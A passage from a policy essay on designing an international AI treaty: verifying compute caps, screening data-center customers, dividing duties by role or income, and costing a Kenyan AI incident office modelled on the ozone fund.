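The parties would have to define a breach of this duty as a failure of effort, such as letting companies rent chips to anonymous customers or ignoring a credible warning past a deadline. They would also have to define "serious" misuse, perhaps by listing attacks on hospitals, power grids and similar targets. Disputes would still be more likely than under a numerical cap.

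All these checks depend on a company that stands between the user and the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, no company screens them or keeps logs. The draft's limit on unmonitored chips would not help much. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fit on two of them. Even Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, would fit on 16 if compressed to one byte per parameter. The inspector could check that the country's police investigate attacks made with such models, but this would do little to prevent the first attack.

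### Whether controls on inference are more invasive

Scher and colleagues claim, with good reason, that controls on inference would be more invasive than limits on training. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, while producing a harmful answer may take a few chips several seconds. Scher and Thiergart point out that to monitor how people use a model, inspectors would have to know about every running copy of it. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and watching that data center closely, but this is impossible once the weights are public.

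An inspector can count the operations in a training run without knowing what the model is learning. Detecting a harmful request to a deployed model, however, often requires reading it. Sometimes even that is not enough, because a request to find weaknesses in a hospital's software, for example, could come from a criminal or from the hospital.

The claim is convincing for rules about what people may ask a model to do. It is much less convincing for a duty to screen data-center customers, because inspectors can check that duty without reading any requests. Checking a cap on training of 10^24 FLOP would require more access than checking customer screening. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, at least at first, and armies and intelligence agencies may use some of those chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*,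 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this conflict between openness and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Checks on training mainly risk exposing the secrets of companies and armies, while checks on misuse threaten users' privacy. A treaty could reduce the risk to privacy by letting companies detect harmful requests with their own filters, which inspectors would test with prepared examples. Some governments would still use the duty to stop misuse as an excuse to watch their critics, so the treaty should not require companies to hand over conversations in bulk.

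### Sites, access and readiness

| | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Screening and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Places to inspect | Every cluster above 16 H100s, possibly thousands | Mainly the offices of companies that rent out chips |
| Access needed | Chips, power lines, networks and samples of the work | Customer files, payments and incident records |
| Usable now | Site visits, chip counts, interviews, protection for whistleblowers | File audits, test purchases, incident reports |
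| Unbuilt or untested | Trusted data centers for re-running, suitable network taps, sensors on large clusters | Trials of these checks on AI companies |
| What a clean result means | Probably no large banned run at the declared sites | The companies make reasonable efforts, though misuse may continue |

Customer screening should need fewer visits, because one audit of a cloud company's records can cover its data centers in a dozen countries. But researchers have given it less attention. Of eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and three include re-running declared work, but only two include customer screening. This is probably because the proposals concentrate on dangerous development.

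The technical tools for checking training limits are much less ready than the human ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These could provide some assurance with little preparation, but may fail if the people involved are loyal or lie well. The other three are security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around these until researchers make substantial progress.

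In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. The 2026 experiments with current sensors are progress toward that. But Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips at once, and none of the experiments shows how well the methods would work on a real cluster of thousands of chips whose operator was trying to deceive the inspector.

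### Inspecting clusters instead of roles

Training is hard to tell from inference, which is a serious problem for any treaty that divides states by role. Malaysia might say that it owes only deployment and hosting duties because its data centers only serve users. To check this, inspectors would have to rule out training there, using the same chip counts, meters and re-running as in the United States. Malaysia would therefore have to accept the same inspections as a developer state to prove that it is not one. Similarly, the NPT's compulsory safeguards apply to the states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

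A treaty could still give developer states separate duties, such as testing models and sending safety files to other governments. But chip inspections should depend on the size of a cluster, not on the host state's role. Inspectors would apply the same checks to every site above a set number of chips. A country without such a site would face only occasional checks that its declaration was true.

The number of chips that should trigger inspection depends on the training cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would have to be close to 16 and would fall as algorithms improved, so inspectors would visit universities in many countries that have no AI industry. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it might be 1,000, because a cluster of that size would need almost eight years to reach the cap. Several smaller sites could train a model together over the internet, so the chip registry would have to include them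 even if inspectors rarely visited. The higher cap would make inspections far more practical, but companies could then lawfully train models with up to 100 times the compute that Scher and colleagues consider safe.

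## Role against income: six states under both rules

Tying inspections to cluster size would determine which data centers inspectors visit, but not who pays for customer screening, incident reports and model testing, or how soon each state must have them in place. An income rule and a role rule give different answers to those two questions.

Under the income rule, high-income states would take on every duty at once and pay into a fund. All other states would get help from the fund and ten more years to comply, the same delay the Montreal Protocol originally allowed. The dividing line is the World Bank's, a national income of $14,005 per person in 2023, and China was just below it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) uses the same line.

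Under the role rule, a development limit would apply to any training run above 10^26 FLOP, hosting duties to any state with large AI data centers, and deployment duties to every state. All three would start on the first day, and there would be no fund. No AI treaty contains either rule.

| State | Roles in late 2026 | Under the income rule | Under the role rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer, host, deployer | All duties now; pays into the fund | Development limit, hosting and deployment duties now |
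| China | Developer, host, deployer | All duties in ten years, with help | The same as the United States |
| UAE | Host, deployer; trains models below the threshold | All duties now; pays into the fund | Hosting and deployment duties now |
| India | Deployer, growing host; trains models below the threshold | All duties in ten years, with help | Hosting and deployment duties now |
| Norway | Mainly a deployer | All duties now; pays into the fund | Deployment duties now; hosting duties for any large AI site |
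| Kenya | Deployer | Deployment duties in ten years, with help | Deployment duties now, without help |

The income rule fits China worst, because China could keep training frontier models for ten years while the United States stopped. Under the same rule, Norway would accept a development limit that restricts nothing. Under the role rule, Norway would have no development limit in practice, but it would also owe nothing to poorer states, which it could easily afford to help.

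India is the example of a poor state that hosts a large cluster. Once Reliance opens its data center at Jamnagar, the role rule would require India to secure and inspect one of the largest clusters in the world. Reliance can pay for the guards, but the government needs its own inspectors who can check on Reliance. The income rule would spare India that expense by exempting the cluster from all security duties for ten years, which seems worse for everyone else.

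The UAE has almost the same duties under both rules, but only because this income rule uses recent figures. The climate convention's lists still put it in the same group as Kenya.

### The case for role

The main argument for dividing duties by role is that it puts each duty on a government that can affect the outcome. Norway could keep a promise to cap frontier training without doing anything, while the same promise from China would change what its companies build.

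Assigning duties by role also keeps the burden on many states light without a list of exemptions. According to United Nations figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such data centers, so hosting duties would place almost no burden on them, whatever their income.

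Lists based on income also become outdated. Desai (2025), in *Justice in climate cooperation*, counts 20 high-income states still outside Annex I, the climate convention's list of industrialized countries. The parties can amend the lists, but Badanova (2025) records few changes. They added eight European states to Annex I, including Croatia and Cyprus, and removed Turkey from Annex II, the list of countries that must provide finance. No Gulf state or large Asian economy has moved, and a state that benefits from lighter obligations has little reason to give them up. The lists never had objective criteria, because states largely chose their own group, as Rajamani (2026) explains in *Untangling the Gordian knot*.

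Desai defends differentiation, but he wants to replace the old groups with a line at three tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year. India, at 2.1 tonnes, would be below the line, and China, at 8.4 tonnes in 2023, would be far above it. This is close to a role rule because it divides states by emissions instead of income. However, a per-person test would suit AI no better than the Montreal Protocol's.

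The role rule has its own weaknesses, besides the difficulty of telling training from inference. Without revision, a compute threshold would become outdated faster than a list of rich countries. Most importantly, we can know that Kenya deploys AI without knowing whether it can afford to police that use.

### The case for income

Deployment duties cost money every year. A state needs staff to answer warnings, investigate incidents and examine models, and they could usually earn more at a bank. When richer and poorer states have the same duties, the poorer ones therefore tend not to meet them, as ICAO's audits showed for aviation inspections in much of Africa.

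There is also an argument from responsibility. Kenya did not train the models it would have to guard against and had no say in their release. The International Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in its 2025 climate opinion. Rajamani considers this a significant step because the court named both historical and current emissions, alongside present capabilities, as grounds for giving states different burdens. Developed countries produced 57 percent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4 percent.

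Past contribution and present wealth identify mostly the same countries for climate change, but not for AI. Norway is rich but has contributed very little to the danger from frontier models, while China has contributed a great deal at a much lower income. The argument from responsibility therefore supports placing obligations on the states that develop AI. Only the argument from capability supports an income rule, and it is a much better argument for giving lower-income states extra time and money than for letting China train frontier models.

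Even for deployment duties, a long delay leaves other countries exposed. If a gang rents chips in a country that has ten years before it must answer warnings, hospitals elsewhere are no better protected than if the country had ignored its duty. Income is also a crude measure of capability. India is far poorer per person than Norway but has many more software engineers. Badanova notes that the court's standard of due diligence likewise depends on each state's circumstances, not only on whether it counts as developed.

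### How the ozone fund pays

The best-known way to help poorer states meet a binding duty is the Multilateral Fund, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol created in 1990. Under the protocol's finance rules (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 10*), the fund "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of the developing countries that qualify for delayed deadlines. The other parties pay for it in proportion to their United Nations dues, and this money must be additional to other aid.

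An incremental cost is the extra amount a country spends because of the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* page lists examples such as new equipment, patents, retraining and technical assistance. Project assessors have to consider any savings, choose the most cost-effective option and avoid counting a cost twice. The fund covers higher running costs only for a transition period.

Suppose a refrigerator factory spends $2 million on new machines and training. The substitute chemical adds $200,000 a year to its costs, and the new machines save $50,000 a year in electricity. With a two-year transition period, the fund could pay $2 million plus two years of the net $150,000, or $2.3 million. After that, the factory would pay the extra cost itself.

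The word "agreed" matters as much as "incremental" because it determines who decides. An Executive Committee with balanced membership from both groups approves the spending. If the parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or award money without support from the other group. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a case study from 1999, called these voting rights "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations".

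Governments had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund by the end of 2025, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The projects it has supported in 144 countries include national ozone units, the small government offices that run licensing and reporting. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/29*, the parties credited this support with a "paramount role" in helping poorer states to comply. Many of those parties receive the money, so they are not neutral, but developing countries did phase out chlorofluorocarbons completely.

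The fund approved $350 million for countries that used small amounts of the chemicals and $3.7 billion for the others. A developing country needed low consumption per person to qualify, but the size of its grants depended largely on its total consumption. An AI fund built on the same principle would probably give much more to India, for inspecting large data centers, than to Kenya.

Donors have also become less generous. The treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, allAfrica later reported. The total is between 41 and 57 percent of the estimated need, and well below the record $965 million for 2024–2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion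 Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). If a treaty with such a strong record can lose this much support, an AI treaty should not rely on its donors to keep paying.

### What the Paris Agreement did with fixed lists

The Paris Agreement still refers to developed and developing countries but does not list the members of either group. Negotiators dropped the old annexes because developed countries refused to keep them and large developing emitters did not want to lose their status. Rajamani describes the result as a compromise that depends on ambiguity, since each state can decide which group it belongs to.

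States still disagree about what they accepted. In the climate case, Argentina told the court that the convention's old categories continue to apply, while South Africa argued that more countries might come to identify as developed. The court said a state's status "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances, but did not say who should assess them. The Green Climate Fund, which serves both treaties, still gives money only to countries outside Annex I.

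The agreement also differentiates by subject, as the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Climate, Trade, and Equity* (2026) sets out:

- **Emissions targets:** every party writes its own, so each decides how much to do.
- **Finance:** developed countries "shall provide" money, and the agreement encourages others to do so voluntarily.
- **Reporting:** common standards apply, but a developing country that lacks capacity can use simpler rules. It has to name the constraint and say how long it needs to fix it.

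A development limit would not work if each state set its own target, because the state most eager to train AI would set the highest cap. The reporting rule is much more useful. It makes a state explain its delay and commit to a date, so a rich state on an old list would find it hard to claim a delay.

The finance rule has produced large promises, but the money has flowed unevenly. Developed countries aim to lead in mobilizing at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries will need an estimated $305 billion a year by then for climate adaptation alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Canada, UK Outline Climate Funding Plans as COP31 Talks Expose Divide*. In 2024, international public funding for adaptation was about a tenth of that amount. The ozone fund is far smaller, but each grant pays for a specific duty, which makes a shortfall easier to see.

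### Role for the duty, income for the deadline and the help

The two rules can work together if role determines what a state owes, and income determines how soon it must comply and how much help it gets. The Basel Convention's Ban Amendment combines role and wealth, but it uses a fixed list to decide which exports are legal. The World Trade Organization's agreement on customs procedures is a closer model. It lets each developing country sort the measures into those it can apply at once, those that need more time, and those that need both time and outside help.

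The deadlines in this table are suggestions for an AI treaty.

| Duty | Who owes it | High-income states | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development limit | Any state with a training run above the threshold | At once | At once |
| Declaring and securing large clusters | Host states | Six months | Six months, with help to train inspectors |
| A law against serious misuse and a contact point for warnings | Every state | Six months | One year, with help |
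| Screening of data-center customers | Host states | One year | Two years, with help |
| An office that investigates incidents and tests models | Every state | One year | Up to four years, with help |

China and India would then have no extra time for frontier training, while Kenya would have time to hire people. The UAE would have to meet the high-income deadlines because the treaty would use current figures. Norway's duties would stay light, but it would help pay for Kenya's.

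Negotiators would have to decide what happens if the money does not arrive. If Kenya's deadlines were fixed, it could be in breach because other governments had not paid. If every deadline depended on payment, donors could suspend the whole scheme by not paying. A sensible treaty would make the law and the contact point unconditional, since they are fairly cheap, and start the four years for the testing office when the first grant arrives.

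A country whose income rises would also lose its extra time, so it might resist being reclassified, as states have with the climate lists. Fixed end dates would help because every state would have the same duties after four years. From then on, a dispute about who counts as poor would affect only who receives money.

### Proposals to share AI's benefits

Proposals for AI aid mostly concern access to the technology, and paying for treaty duties is only one possible use of the money. Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefit sharing. Governments or companies could share the inputs to AI, such as computing power and data. They could widen access to finished systems, for instance through cheaper hosted services or open-weight models. They could also transfer some of the profits or tax revenue, perhaps through a global development fund.

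Only a transfer of money would directly pay an incident investigator in Nairobi. Free access to a model might help her work, but it would also increase the AI use she has to police. Shared computing power could turn a deployer state into a host state, with more duties.

Dennis and colleagues think benefits could persuade states to join safety agreements if access depended on compliance. But they also warn that markets might spread AI widely without benefit sharing, that states with competing interests might never agree on it, and that wider access could put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Powerful governments might also use the benefits to coerce weaker ones. Coercion is a considerable danger, given the American suspension of June 2026 and the private terms of the Gulf chip deals. A fund with the ozone treaty's voting rules would make it harder, because no single donor could withdraw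 a grant over an unrelated dispute.

The United Nations has a forum for such proposals, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the General Assembly gave it no new regular budget when it created it in August 2025. The forum relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce a framework on AI capacity and access that would link regional hubs, shared computing and datasets in many languages with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. A voluntary fund is easier to start than the ozone fund was, but a state cannot plan a permanent office around money that may stop. Dennis and colleagues recommend beginning at once with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure, while governments discuss larger schemes.

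### An estimate for an office in Nairobi

Kenya's National Ozone Unit is a useful comparison for an AI incident office because it is a small body that exists to meet treaty duties. The Ozone Secretariat lists $401,857 in approved funding for Kenya's current institutional strengthening projects, which pay for this kind of office, but does not state the period covered. If the period is two or three years, the funding is between $134,000 and $201,000 a year, including the fees of the United Nations agency involved.

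The Kenya Institutional Strengthening Project's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2023 describes at least three posts: a coordinator, an assistant for data and reporting, and a secretary. Divided among three posts, the grant comes to roughly $45,000 to $67,000 a year for each, including office costs. Kenya may add its own money, so the true cost could be higher.

The AI office would need more people. Staffing a contact point at all hours, or 168 hours a week, takes five people once holidays are counted. Three more could investigate reports and answer other governments. Four engineers could test models, and they would earn twice the ozone unit's rate because companies would compete to hire them. Eight H100 GPUs, enough to run many open-weight models, would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices and might last three years.

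| Item | Assumption | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point and investigations | 8 posts at $60,000 | $480,000 |
| Model testing | 4 posts at $120,000 | $480,000 |
| Eight H100s | Purchase spread over three years, plus the same again for power, space and repairs | $170,000 |
| Total | | About $1.1 million |

The weakest part of this estimate is the engineers' pay. The total would range from about $0.7 million, with the lowest figure per post and no premium for engineers, to about $1.5 million, with the highest figure and triple pay for engineers. Technical work can also cost much more than administration. The ozone fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring, or about $3.1 million each, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting executive committee*.

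The ozone fund had approved about $10.1 million for Kenya by the end of 2025. The AI office would cost that much over nine years. But some of the expense would not be incremental. If an existing cyber response team took over the night and weekend shifts, Kenya might need four fewer posts and save $240,000 a year.

Sharing would save more. If ten countries used one testing team and one set of chips, each would pay about $65,000 a year for testing instead of $650,000, and Kenya's total would fall to about $545,000. At that price, offices in all 144 countries the ozone fund has assisted would cost about $78 million a year, a third of the fund's yearly budget for 2027–2029.

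These offices would need money indefinitely, whereas the ozone treaty's list covers extra running costs only during a transition. In practice, the ozone fund has supported government offices for longer. The Kenya Institutional Strengthening Project reported that Kenya's ozone project was in its thirteenth phase in the year to June 2025. An AI fund should promise ongoing support openly, because a country is unlikely to hire engineers for an office that may close in three years.

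If the parties shared the $78 million by the ozone fund's rule, Norway would pay and China, as a developing country under that treaty, would not have to. If they used the formula suggested earlier for a compensation fund, nine-tenths by computing power and one-tenth by United Nations dues, the United States would pay about $53 million a year, China would pay about $9 million, and Norway would pay much less than under the ozone rule. Giving United Nations dues a larger weight would raise Norway's share and still require China to contribute.
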